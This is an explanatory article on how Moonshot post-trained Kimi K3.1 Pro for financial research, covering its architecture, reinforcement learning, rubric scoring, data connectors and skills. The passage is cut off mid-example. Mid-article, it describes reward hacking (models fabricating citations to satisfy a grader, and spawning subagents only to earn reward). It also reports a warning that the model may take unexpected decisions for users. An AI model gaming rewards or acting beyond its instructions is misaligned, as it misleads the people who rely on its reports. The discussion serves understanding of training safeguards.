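# Kimi K3.1 Pro: how Moonshot tuned its flagship model for financial research

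## What Moonshot released and what "tuned for financial research" means

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write, program and answer questions. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released it early on 24 October 2026, Beijing time. A news flash on a Chinese financial portal, 东方财富网's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro和K3.1 Pro Highspeed* (2026), is time-stamped 01:21. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the release date as Friday 23 October, which it still was in the United States. The model is an upgrade of Kimi K3, the flagship that Moonshot released in July. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, reports "substantial improvements across coding, 3D creation, financial research, and other agentic capabilities".

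On 29 October the payments and commerce news site PYMNTS described the release more narrowly: "Moonshot tuned its flagship for financial research". The line appears in the highlights above *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* (2026), an article that led with Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon and a price cut at OpenAI. K3.1 Pro is a general model for programmers, designers and equity analysts alike, though someone who read only that line could take it for a specialist finance model. Moonshot released it in a standard version and a Highspeed version that produces text two to three times as fast, with no separate version for finance.

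"Tuned" is still a fair word. Moonshot trained K3 further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, the training software scores the attempts, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists financial research among four areas in which Moonshot expanded this training, alongside coding, 3D creation and long-running agent tasks. Moonshot itself describes joint training across "hundreds of downstream domains" and claims gains in every one. Finance was therefore one named target among many, and probably not the top priority, since the company's first test results are for coding and Franzen found the most dramatic gains in sustained coding and work with software tools. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from parts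 of the training to limit the model's usefulness for cyberattacks.

### The company

Yang Zhilin and several partners founded Moonshot in 2023. Yang, now the chief executive, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026). Moonshot sells its models under the Kimi name through a chatbot on the web and on phones, Kimi Work for research and office tasks, Kimi Code for programmers, and a paid interface (API) that lets other companies' software call the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. China Daily, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that by October a further private round had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion and that the company was aiming to list its shares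 in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

Moonshot is about to list its shares, which gives it an obvious reason to court paying professionals. Its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue, meaning its current recurring income projected over a year, above $200 million at the time of the May round. Bloomberg put it at $300 million in June and over $1 billion by August. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, relays the Bloomberg figures and describes the strain on Moonshot of pursuing both the best test scores and fast sales growth with a limited supply of chips. In the week before K3.1 Pro came out, two Chinese rivals, DeepSeek and MiniMax, released much cheaper models. DeepSeek emphasized complete software projects and MiniMax emphasized operating a computer across several applications, while Moonshot emphasized 3D modelling and financial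 research.

Moonshot charges well above its domestic rivals, so it needs customers who will pay more to have hard tasks done well. Analysts at banks and funds fit that description better than most people. This is an inference from the prices and timing, but it would explain why the first paragraph of the announcement mentions financial research and not hundreds of other fields. The customers need not be Chinese, since Moonshot said early in 2026 that it earned far more abroad than at home.

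### The five steps of financial research

"Financial research" can mean anything from looking up a share price to advising on a merger. For an analyst who covers a listed company, it consists mainly of five steps. The example will be an invented manufacturer with 100 million shares and no debt.

1. **Find the filings and data.** The analyst collects annual and quarterly reports, results announcements, transcripts of calls with investors, share prices and industry statistics. It is easy to miss a document, or to pick up one that a later filing has replaced.
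2. **Reconcile the figures across documents.** Two filings often give different numbers for what looks like the same thing. The manufacturer first reported revenue of $400 million for last year; after selling a division, it restated the figure as $380 million. The analyst has to notice, and has to know that the restated figure is the one to compare with next year's.
3. **Build a financial model.** This is a spreadsheet that derives a company's future results or value from stated assumptions. Suppose revenue grows by 10%, operating profit is 15% of revenue, and tax takes a quarter of the profit. Next year's profit after tax is then 380 × 1.10 × 0.15 × 0.75, or about $47 million.
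4. **Judge value.** A common method converts future cash into what it is worth today. If a company will produce cash of *C* next year, growing at a rate *g* for ever after, and investors demand a return of *r*, the company is worth *C* / (*r* − *g*). Treat the $47 million as cash, take 9% for *r* and 3% for *g*, and the manufacturer is worth about $784 million, or $7.84 a share. The analyst compares that with the market price.
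5. **Write the report.** The reader, usually an investor or a superior, gets a conclusion, the reasons for it, the main risks, and sources that allow someone else to check the figures.

A small mistake early in this sequence affects the final valuation. An analyst who missed the restatement and started from $400 million would arrive at $8.25 a share instead of $7.84, about 5% too high, even though every formula in the spreadsheet was correct. A change in judgement can have a larger effect. If investors demand a return of 8% instead of 9%, the same company is worth about $9.40 a share, a fifth more. It is much easier to train and score a model on reconciling the accounts, which has a correct answer that a colleague or a test can check, than on choosing a discount rate, for which there are only better and worse arguments.

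The most specific list of what Moonshot's upgrade covers is in a launch-day item on the Chinese finance site 金融界, *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，完整模型权重计划11月4日前开放* (2026). It lists finding material, checking data across documents, building financial models and analysing earnings, all from end to end. The site labels the item as AI-generated, so the wording may be unreliable. If the list is accurate, it matches the first three steps almost exactly but covers only part of judging value. Earnings analysis means working out what drove a company's profit, which doesn't settle whether its shares are cheap.

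That list doesn't include report writing, but Moonshot was already selling a product that did it. Deep Research, one of the first Kimi products of this kind, takes a question and handles everything "from task planning to report delivery", according to Moonshot's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*. It runs on a model that Moonshot trained for the purpose.

### The basic terms

Language models process text in **tokens**, each about a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually bill by the token. The **context window** is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. K3.1 Pro's window is about one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words at the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token. That is enough for several long annual reports. The size matters most for reconciling figures, since a model can compare two filings directly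 only if both fit in the window. A large window does not ensure that the model will notice when $400 million in one filing has become $380 million in the other.

Language models are trained in two stages. In **pretraining**, the first and longest, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection and picks up most of its general knowledge, including what a balance sheet is and how companies tend to describe a bad year. **Post-training** is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model carries out tasks. K3.1 Pro had no new pretraining, as 虎嗅网 points out; Moonshot put much more computing power into post-training instead. The model is also the same size as K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot rounds the total up when it calls the model "3T-class", and some news reports give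 the figure as three trillion. The improvement in finance therefore doesn't come from a larger model or from new pretraining on financial text.

An **agent** is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, code and spreadsheets. A plain chatbot asked for a company's revenue may give a figure from its pretraining data, possibly years out of date. An agent can search for the latest filing, open it, run code to compare its tables with last year's, and put the result in a spreadsheet. Moonshot counts financial research among the model's "agentic capabilities" because hardly any of the five steps above consists of answering a single question. The quality of the result therefore depends on the tools and data the agent can use as well as on the model.

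A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Some benchmarks come from outside researchers and can be rerun by other people. Companies also write internal benchmarks and score their own models on them, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. The finance results that Moonshot published at the launch are mostly from internal benchmarks. *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (邹, 2026) reports results on OfficeQA Pro v2, which tests the analysis of financial documents, and on three internal benchmarks for financial modelling, financial research and business operations.

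A model has **open weights** if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run it on their own computers. Many people call such models "open-source", a term O'Brien uses for AI whose key components anyone may examine, modify and build upon. Open weights are useful to a financial firm because it can run the model without sending its documents to Moonshot.

### From K3 to the published weights

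Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, with the same one-million-token context window that K3.1 Pro has. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters. The launch page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, showed what the model could produce "across financial consulting and scientific research", and the first example was an interactive research site on 42 years of the industry that makes specialised AI chips. In September, Moonshot released a finance package, a set of additions to Kimi for financial work. By the time K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Moonshot had been trying to attract financial users for at least three months.

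K3.1 Pro is also the first Kimi model with "Pro" in its name. In *Kimi迭代3万亿参数大模型 首次推出Pro版本模型* (2026), the business magazine Caixin (财新网) interprets the label as a way to leave room for cheaper models in the same series. 虎嗅网 has heard that Moonshot is developing a cheaper, faster Flash version and plans to make its next flagship even larger.

On launch day K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own products and its API. The company promised to publish the full weights by 4 November, and on 5 November TechNode reported that they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

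## How further training changed the model

Further training changed the values of K3's parameters but not its design. Much of what K3.1 Pro can do with a company's accounts therefore comes from K3, particularly from how Moonshot kept such a large model affordable to run and extended its context window to a million tokens.

### The base model

K3 is a **mixture of experts**, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters, rather than all of them as in an ordinary language model. In 92 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced one large network with 896 smaller ones, the experts. A small component called the router scores each expert for the incoming token and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores. Two further experts process every token. As a result, each token uses a little under 4% of the 2.8 trillion parameters and takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would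 in an ordinary model of 104 billion parameters. The computers that run K3 still have to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory.

Codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's experts are not agents or separately trained models, but all learn together from the first step of pretraining. The word "expert" can therefore mislead by suggesting that one of the 896 handles accounting and that Moonshot could have trained that one harder. Training can become uneven when a few experts attract most of the tokens, learn most from them and then attract even more, while others learn nothing. K3's training software counters this by giving every expert a handicap, which it recalculates from each batch of router scores to keep the load even.

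Moonshot's previous generation, K2, used 8 of 384 experts for each token. K3 uses 16, but each receives a list of 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (腾讯科技, 2026) points out that the total amount of data going to the chosen experts in each layer is therefore the same as before.

Tim Rots, a programmer who independently rebuilt the architecture from Moonshot's technical report, reproduced its exact size of 2.778 trillion parameters, of which 104.1 billion are active. Some news reports round the total to three trillion. 腾讯科技 notes that Moonshot did not disclose the chips, number of training tokens, or hours of computing used to pretrain K3.

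### How a million tokens became affordable

A language model uses **attention** to relate words to one another. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what information is relevant to this token), a key (what kind of information the token contains) and a value (the information itself). In standard attention, the model compares each new query with the keys of all earlier tokens and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. This is precise but takes a lot of computation and memory. The millionth token requires a million comparisons, a full million-token window requires about half a trillion, and the model has to keep all the keys and values in memory throughout. It repeats this process many times in every layer.

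**Kimi Delta Attention**, which K3 has in 69 of its 93 layers, keeps a running summary instead. The summary is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, and it stays that size however long the text becomes. Each layer has 96 of these tables. For every token, the model updates a table *S* as follows, where *k* is the token's key and *v* its value:

*S*(new) = (*I* − *β k kᵀ*) · Diag(*α*) · *S*(old) + *β k vᵀ*

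Diag(*α*) multiplies each of the table's 128 rows by its own retention rate between 0 and 1, so some information lasts through a whole document while other information fades within a few tokens. The bracket then removes what the table currently returns for the key *k* (*I* is the identity matrix, which alone would leave the table unchanged). The last term writes the new value under that key, and *β* sets how completely it replaces the old one. To read from the table, the model multiplies it by the current query, which takes the same amount of computation at token one million as at token ten.

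The invented manufacturer first reported revenue of $400 million and later restated it as $380 million. In a greatly simplified version, one key stands for "last year's revenue", and the model stores 400 under it when it processes the first filing. When the model reaches the restatement, the update removes the 400 and stores 380. Without the removal, the table would hold both values under the same key and return a blend.

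But an analyst reconciling the two filings needs both figures, and a fixed-size table can't hold a million tokens exactly. Moonshot therefore kept a compressed form of standard attention in the other 24 layers, roughly one after every three new layers. The standard-attention layers can still retrieve the exact $400 million figure from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

The saving is large, but the memory for those 24 layers still grows with every token. By codepointer's figures, the stored attention data for one full window takes up about 29 gigabytes, compared with about 112 gigabytes if all 93 layers used the compressed standard attention. For texts below about 2,900 tokens, K3's design needs more memory, because the tables take up their full space from the first token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* cites Moonshot's claim that text production is up to 6.3 times as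 fast with a million tokens in the window.

There is less evidence on whether K3 makes good use of a full window. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept everything it found in the million-token window and 91.2 when the software condensed the material after 300,000 tokens. Keeping everything did little harm, but it didn't beat using a summary. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 74.7, against 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) makes the fair objection that Moonshot's report on K3 gives only benchmark scores at this length and doesn't directly measure how the attention mechanism behaves. For financial work, a more useful test would hide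 two conflicting revenue figures far apart in a set of filings and check whether the model finds both.

### More reinforcement learning

When long contexts take less compute to process, training on long tasks takes less compute too. According to codepointer's account of the technical report, Moonshot could run reinforcement learning with a million-token window on a few hundred processors. This made K3 a good starting point for the kind of training Moonshot later expanded.

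K3 had already gone through three stages of post-training. Moonshot first trained it to imitate good examples. It then used reinforcement learning to produce nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it merged the nine into one. The final model attempted tasks, and Moonshot rewarded each token it wrote according to how much more probable that token was under the matching specialised version than under the final model. Finance was not one of the three fields, so any finance tasks would have come under "general" or "agentic".

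Moonshot AI gives no figure for the extra computing power it used to train K3.1 Pro. It trained a single model jointly on tasks from hundreds of fields, so practice in one field can help or harm performance in another. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on a predecessor of K3, states that training on image tasks also raised scores on text-only tests. The score on LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long texts, rose from 56.7% to 58.9%, and scores on two tests of academic knowledge rose by about two points. These gains are modest, but they suggest that K3.1 Pro could have become better at reading annual reports partly through tasks unrelated to finance.

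Much of the work behind the upgrade was engineering. An agent in training needs a **sandbox**, a virtual computer where it can open files and run code without affecting anything outside. K3's training and evaluation used more than 51 million sandboxes. A sandbox can sit idle for up to about 98% of its life while the model computes its next step, so Moonshot's software freezes it in 133 milliseconds and restarts it in 49. The scorer can also work on a disposable copy of the sandbox, which in a finance task would let it change an input in the finished spreadsheet without altering the original.

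Scheduling is a problem because attempts at long tasks differ enormously in length. If the processors waited for the slowest attempt in every round, most would sit idle. K3's software ends a round once a set share of the attempts has finished and resumes the rest in the next round. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot says it improved both the sandboxes and the scheduling, and built a shared platform for checking the quality of training tasks. It says that, because of this work, adding computing power yields "stable, predictable returns". Outsiders can't check that claim without knowing how much computing power Moonshot used.

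K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference between them measures the combined effect of the new post-training. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Artificial Analysis found a gain of about 11 points on its general index, and 虎嗅网 notes that the model improved more on agent tasks than on some tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. That is to be expected if the training mainly taught the model how to work through tasks and added few new facts.

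Moonshot warned in July that K3's training, with its emphasis on long, hard tasks, might also lead the model to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it met a minor problem or an ambiguous instruction. A programmer may not mind this, but an analyst who forgot to specify a discount rate would probably rather be asked for one than receive a finished valuation based on a rate the model picked.

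### One training cycle

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model makes several separate attempts at a task. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, and the next cycle starts with the adjusted model.

*Kimi K2.5* gives the objective that Moonshot used for that model, and K3.1 Pro may well use a later variant. With shorter symbols, the training software tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

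*L* = E [ (1/*N*) Σⱼ Σᵢ ( Clip(*ρ*ᵢⱼ, *α*, *β*) · (*r*ⱼ − *r̄*) − *τ* (log *ρ*ᵢⱼ)² ) ]

E is the average over tasks, *j* numbers the attempts at a task, *i* numbers the tokens in an attempt, and *N* is the total number of tokens. The key term, *r*ⱼ − *r̄*, is the attempt's **advantage**, which is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same task. The ratio *ρ*ᵢⱼ is a token's probability under the model being adjusted, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the attempt. Training pushes this ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative.

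The other parts keep the model from changing too fast. "Clip" switches off the push for any token whose probability has already moved outside a permitted range. The limits of that range, *α* and *β*, are unrelated to the *α* and *β* of the attention formula. The term with *τ* penalises every movement away from the older version, and large movements much more than small ones. The Kimi Team found the clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

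In an invented example, the model receives the manufacturer's two filings and has to forecast next year's profit after tax, assuming that revenue grows by 10%, operating profit is 15% of revenue and tax is a quarter of operating profit. The correct answer, calculated from the restated revenue, is $47.0 million. An answer within $0.1 million of it earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

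| Attempt | What the model did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Used the restated revenue and all the assumptions | $47.0 million | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | Started from the original $400 million | $49.5 million | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | Left out the tax | $62.7 million | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | Left out the growth | $42.8 million | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 0.25, so attempt A has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each of the others has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in A, including the search that turned up the restatement, and lowers the probability of everything in B, including the sensible parts. Over thousands of tasks this roughly evens out, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

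If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about correctness from the task. Useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time. These change as the model improves, so a large training run needs a steady supply of new tasks.

An error in the answer key does more damage. Suppose whoever wrote the task had missed the restatement and entered $49.5 million as the correct answer. B would then have an advantage of +0.75 and A would have −0.25, so training would teach the model to ignore restated figures. The formula can't detect this error. With hundreds of fields in one run, nobody is likely to read every task, which is presumably why Moonshot mentions its quality platform alongside the faster hardware and software.

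Moonshot also trains its models to be brief. K3 received a reward of −1 whenever it exceeded the token budget for a problem. *Kimi K2.5* reports that a related method shortened an earlier model's output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Most of these were probably unnecessary, but analysts also catch mistakes by checking figures twice, and a small average effect on benchmarks may not reveal harm to performance on long financial tasks.

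### Scoring a written report

Unlike a profit forecast, which has a correct value under given assumptions, a report on whether the manufacturer's shares are worth buying has no single correct answer. Two good analysts may reach opposite conclusions from the same filings, so a program can't score the report by comparing it with an answer key. Instead, a second language model usually reads the report and scores it against a **rubric**, a list of criteria with points for each.

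Moonshot has used rubrics at least since *Kimi K2* (2025), which combined checkable rewards with the model's scores of its own open-ended answers. *Kimi K2.5* describes separate scoring models for search agents, coding agents and agents that produce documents. These models graded qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail, strict obedience to instructions and visual quality. These criteria suit a general assistant, but a company report can do well on all of them and still contain a wrong revenue figure. Moonshot used the scoring models in addition to rewards from checkable results, which helps on tasks that have such results.

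A model under training will find whatever earns points, including ways that the author of the rubric never intended. This is **reward hacking**, and it requires no intention to deceive. Some attempts happen to exploit a gap in the rubric, they score well, and the update makes more of them. Suppose that a rubric scores reports by the share of figures that carry a source, and that two attempts at a report each contain eight figures:

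- Report E gives a correct source for six figures and marks the other two as unconfirmed.
- Report F gives a source for all eight, but three of the cited filings don't contain the figure.

A scorer that only looks for citations gives E 0.75 and F 1.00. The average is 0.875, so F has an advantage of +0.125 and the training makes false citations more likely. A scorer that opens the filings gives F five out of eight, or 0.625. The average is then 0.6875, so E has an advantage of +0.0625. Even if both scorers use the same wording ("every figure has a source"), the result depends on whether they check the sources. Checking takes far more computing power because the scorer also has to read the filings.

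Moonshot has itself had to deal with models exploiting their rewards. *Kimi K2.5* describes how Moonshot trained a model to divide work among subordinate agents and rewarded it for creating them. The model could earn this reward by creating many agents without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot added a reward for finished subtasks and gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero. It also used several rubrics so that the model couldn't adapt to the weaknesses of one. For K3, according to codepointer, Moonshot designed rewards assuming the model would cheat. A web development project that failed to build, or that faked its result, earned nothing.

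Comparable safeguards for finance would include opening cited filings, recalculating spreadsheets and changing an assumption to see whether the forecast changes. These checks would catch a false source or a total that was typed in rather than calculated, but they would not show whether a 9% discount rate was reasonable. On questions like that, the model can only learn the opinion of whoever wrote the rubric.

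### Why not pretrain on financial text?

The obvious alternative is to train a model on a large amount of financial text from the start. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bloomberg, the financial data company, did this with a 50-billion-parameter model. Its training collection contained 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open models of about its size on financial tasks and still did well on general ones. At the time, this looked like the way for a company to use a large private archive.

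GPT-4, however, outperformed BloombergGPT on a test in which a model answers a series of questions about the tables and text in earnings reports, often with some arithmetic. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly, with no special financial training that OpenAI had announced. BloombergGPT had scored 43%. General models still did worse than small, specially trained models at some narrower tasks, such as picking out the names of companies and people.

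GPT-4 was a newer model with far more extensive post-training, so the comparison changed several things at once and doesn't show that financial text is useless. Developers still build finance models by continuing to pretrain a general model on financial documents, and the result can beat general models of similar size. But much better reasoning can apparently make up for a lot of missing specialist training, and a general model's training data usually includes plenty of annual reports anyway.

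The two kinds of training also teach different things. Pretraining on filings gives a model the vocabulary of accounting and facts that start to go out of date once the filings are collected. Reinforcement learning can reward it for opening a later filing, noticing a restatement and entering the correct figure in the spreadsheet. A model that already has the vocabulary probably still lacks those habits. A firm with unusual private documents may still be right to train on them, but Moonshot, which sells one model to everybody, had good reason to use its computing power for post-training.

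### The missing part of the recipe

Moonshot has therefore explained its general method fairly well, mostly in its reports on earlier models, but it hasn't disclosed the part that produced the improvement in finance. As far as is publicly known, it has not released the finance tasks or described them in enough detail to tell whether they resemble an analyst's work. It also hasn't disclosed what share of the training they made up, or which people or models wrote them and scored the attempts. Experienced analysts would write different rubrics from programmers, and a language model that wrote both the tasks and the answers might pass on its own mistakes.

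The most useful missing evidence is a test that isolates the effect of the finance tasks. Moonshot would train one copy of K3 on all the tasks and another on all but the finance tasks, with the same amount of computing power, and then compare them on the same financial work. A large difference would justify saying that the model was tuned specifically for finance. If the copies did almost equally well, the improvement would be due to better searching, spreadsheet work and persistence, learned from the other fields. The gains on Moonshot's internal finance tests are compatible with either result. The experiment would be expensive, and few companies publish one for every field they advertise, but without it nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the improvement is specific to finance.

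### The removal of cybersecurity material

The company removed cybersecurity material from parts of K3.1 Pro's training as a safeguard. It reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safeguard.

This was a change from February, when *Kimi K2.5* listed a score of 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, among the model's achievements. Moonshot's American rivals can refuse or redirect risky requests on their own servers. In Moonshot's programming test for K3, which includes some security tasks, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 80 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a weaker model. But K3.1 Pro has open weights, so anyone who downloads it can run it without such a filter, and Moonshot has to limit what the model learns instead.

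The limit is fairly mild. If the two scores are shares of tasks solved, the failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the version without the safeguard. Artificial Analysis also gave K3.1 Pro high cyber scores. This is not very surprising, since Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining, and the model would have kept what K3 learned about security there. The further training also made the model better at programming, which is useful for both defending and attacking software. The American standards agency NIST evaluated K3's cyber abilities before K3.1 Pro came out, partly with a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Repeating those tests on the new weights would show, without relying on Moonshot's internal test, whether the upgrade as a whole made the model more or less capable at cyber tasks.

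## How the model gets data and produces a financial report

K3.1 Pro's weights don't contain today's share prices or last week's company results. Almost all of its general knowledge comes from K3's pretraining, before July 2026. It can probably recall Nvidia's revenue for an earlier year, because many documents repeat the figure, but it can't tell from memory whether the company has since restated it. The model is useful to an analyst only if other software supplies current data while it works.

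### The September package

On 17 September 2026, five weeks before K3.1 Pro came out, Moonshot began offering such data to the finance industry in a package with more than ten data sources, nine "skills" (written procedures for particular tasks) and security measures. According to Moonshot's announcement, reprinted in full by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, every user of the kimi.com chatbot can install the skills and data sources. They also work in Kimi Code and in Kimi Work, a desktop application that can read and write files on the user's computer. Companies can use Kimi Hosted Agents, a service that runs agents in an environment the company can configure and audit.

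Moonshot built all this for K3, and K3.1 Pro later became available in the same chatbot and applications. Access to the financial databases comes with these products, not with the open weights, so a bank that downloads the weights has to connect the model to data it already pays for.

The announcement lists Wind, Eastmoney, S&P Global, the newswire 财联社 and Caixin as the main data providers. It also lists two sources of legal and company records. China Money Network (2026), summarizing a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, adds Crunchbase and several free public sources.

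| Source | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|
| Wind (万得) | Prices, company accounts and economic data, especially for China |
| Eastmoney (东方财富) | Share prices, company announcements and news from Chinese markets |
| S&P Global | Company accounts, results by division and region, business relationships |
| 财联社 | Fast news for investors |
| Caixin (财新) | Business news and economic data |
| Tianyancha (天眼查) | Registration, ownership and court records of Chinese companies |
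| 元典法律 | Laws and regulations |
| Crunchbase | Funding rounds and investors of private companies |
| EDGAR | Official filings by companies listed in the United States |
| FRED | Economic series, such as interest rates and inflation, from the US Federal Reserve |
| IMF and World Bank | Economic statistics by country |

EDGAR has the documents that companies filed, while a commercial database has figures that someone has already extracted and arranged. The database is quicker to use, but the extraction can introduce errors. Even QVeris' *Best Financial Data APIs for Kimi* (2026), a guide from a data vendor, recommends EDGAR for filings and FRED for economic series. News articles can explain why a company closed a factory, but the cost of closing it should come from the accounts. Caixin's (2025) announcement of its partnership with Moonshot describes answers that draw on its articles and link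 to the originals.

Moonshot gives little detail about what Kimi receives from S&P Global. Anthropic's *Using S&P Global data for financial analysis*, a guide for users of the rival model Claude, lists data on companies' suppliers, customers and competitors, and on their revenue and operating income by division. It also describes a tool that works out which quarters to compare when two companies have different financial years. Kimi may receive more than this, or less.

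Coverage also varies by country. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Datasource*, the manual for the data plugin in Kimi Code, the plugin provides live prices for mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, but only past prices and financial statements for other major markets. Company registration records cover only mainland China. World Bank data covers 189 countries and goes back more than 50 years, which helps with comparing economies but is of little use for reviewing one company's quarterly results.

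### One call to a data source

Kimi reaches these sources through the **Model Context Protocol** (MCP), a common standard that lets models call outside data sources and tools. A language model can only write text and can't open a database by itself, so it depends on a **harness**, the software that gives it tools and runs its steps.

If an analyst asks for an online retailer's revenue last year, the model writes a short request that names a tool and fills in its fields, perhaps `income_statement(company="Example Retail", year=2025, currency="USD")`. The harness checks the request against the tool's schema, which describes the fields the tool accepts. Moonshot AI advises developers to mark the mandatory fields and forbid any others. If the year is mandatory, a request without one fails instead of returning data for a default year. The check can't detect a year that is valid but wrong, though.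 Schemas also take up space in the context window, so Moonshot recommends loading them only when needed once there are dozens of tools.

Before the request goes out, the user may have to give permission. Some plugins send the user to the provider's own site to sign in and authorise access, according to Moonshot AI's help page *Plugins*. Kimi Work also has a setting that controls when the agent pauses. "Ask permission" makes it pause at each sensitive step, while "Full access" lets it run to the end (Moonshot AI, *Kimi Work*, 2026). During the call, Kimi displays a notice that it is using the plugin.

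The tool then returns its data, such as revenue of $1,000 million from the 2025 annual report. The harness adds this text to the context window, where the model processes it together with the user's question and everything else it has collected. The model can now write the figure in its report and cite the source. Moonshot promises that users can trace key figures back to the original source and see how the provider defines them.

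MCP delivers the data but doesn't check the finished report against it. The model could still write 1,100 where the database had 1,000, or cite the wrong filing. Citations make such errors easier to find if someone checks the source. K3 was already about as good as its rivals at calling tools. On MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use through MCP, Moonshot AI reports a score of 84.2 for K3 and between 82.6 and 84.7 for the other models it compared.

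### The nine skills

A **skill** is a set of instructions that a model loads for one kind of task. It may specify which documents to collect, the order of the work and what the finished file should contain. According to *S&P Global brings financial skills to AI agents with new plugin*, from S&P Global's AI subsidiary Kensho, skills are meant to get agents to do a task in a consistent, reproducible way. Firms can adapt S&P's skills to their own needs. A skill doesn't change the model's parameters, unlike the reinforcement learning that produced K3.1 Pro. The same skill can produce better work when a better model follows it.

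Moonshot developed its nine finance skills with analysts, fund managers and investment bankers. In English, their names are roughly:

- institutional financial modelling
- institutional research report
- institutional slides
- dynamic financial charts
- earnings review
- map of consensus forecasts
- portfolio review
- morning briefing on holdings
- Hong Kong IPO lens, for companies about to list their shares there

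Four of the nine (the financial model, research report, slides and charts) are kinds of output that an analyst could need for almost any company. The others are recurring jobs. Moonshot's plugins combine skills with several MCP connections. The earnings-review skill can therefore include instructions to compare a company's results with last year's, while the connections supply the results.

Users can also make their own skills. In one of Moonshot AI's *Use Cases*, Kimi Work researches ten years of Warren Buffett's holdings, writes a "Buffett Investing Skill" from what it finds, and applies the skill to the user's portfolio. This quickly makes a method reusable. But if the model misjudges why Buffett bought a share, the mistake goes into the skill and affects every portfolio the user later checks with it. The skills that working analysts helped write should be less prone to this problem.

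### An earnings review in five steps

The online retailer from earlier has just published its 2026 results, and an analyst asks Kimi for an earnings review. Revenue is $1,200 million. It was $1,000 million in the previous year's annual report, so it appears to have grown by 20% (1,200 / 1,000 − 1).

The model first has to find the documents. With the new results announcement, last year's annual report and a table from a database, it can do a calculation, but the result may be wrong. In the full new filing, the figure for the previous year is $1,050 million. According to a note, the retailer now counts delivery fees as revenue and has restated the earlier year to match.

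In the second step, reconciling the figures, the agent must detect that this year's $1,200 million includes delivery fees, unlike last year's $1,000 million. Last year's comparable figure is $1,050 million, so growth is 1,200 / 1,050 − 1, or 14.3%.

Checking each figure against its source would not catch this mistake, because the 1,200 is in the new filing and the 1,000 is in the old one. The agent also has to check whether the two numbers measure the same thing. A good skill would make it compare last year's figure in the two filings before calculating any growth rate and, if the figures differ, stop to explain why. Users who don't want to rely on the skill can ask for this check in their request. For long tasks, Moonshot recommends stating what evidence would make a result acceptable, and an analyst could require every growth rate to use two figures from the same filing.

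The third step is the financial model. Suppose it projects revenue for three more years at last year's growth rate. Revenue reaches $2,074 million at 20% growth, compared with $1,791 million at the restated rate of 14.3%. The missed restatement makes the revenue forecast about 16% too high, and profit will be too high by at least as much if the model calculates it as a fixed share of revenue.

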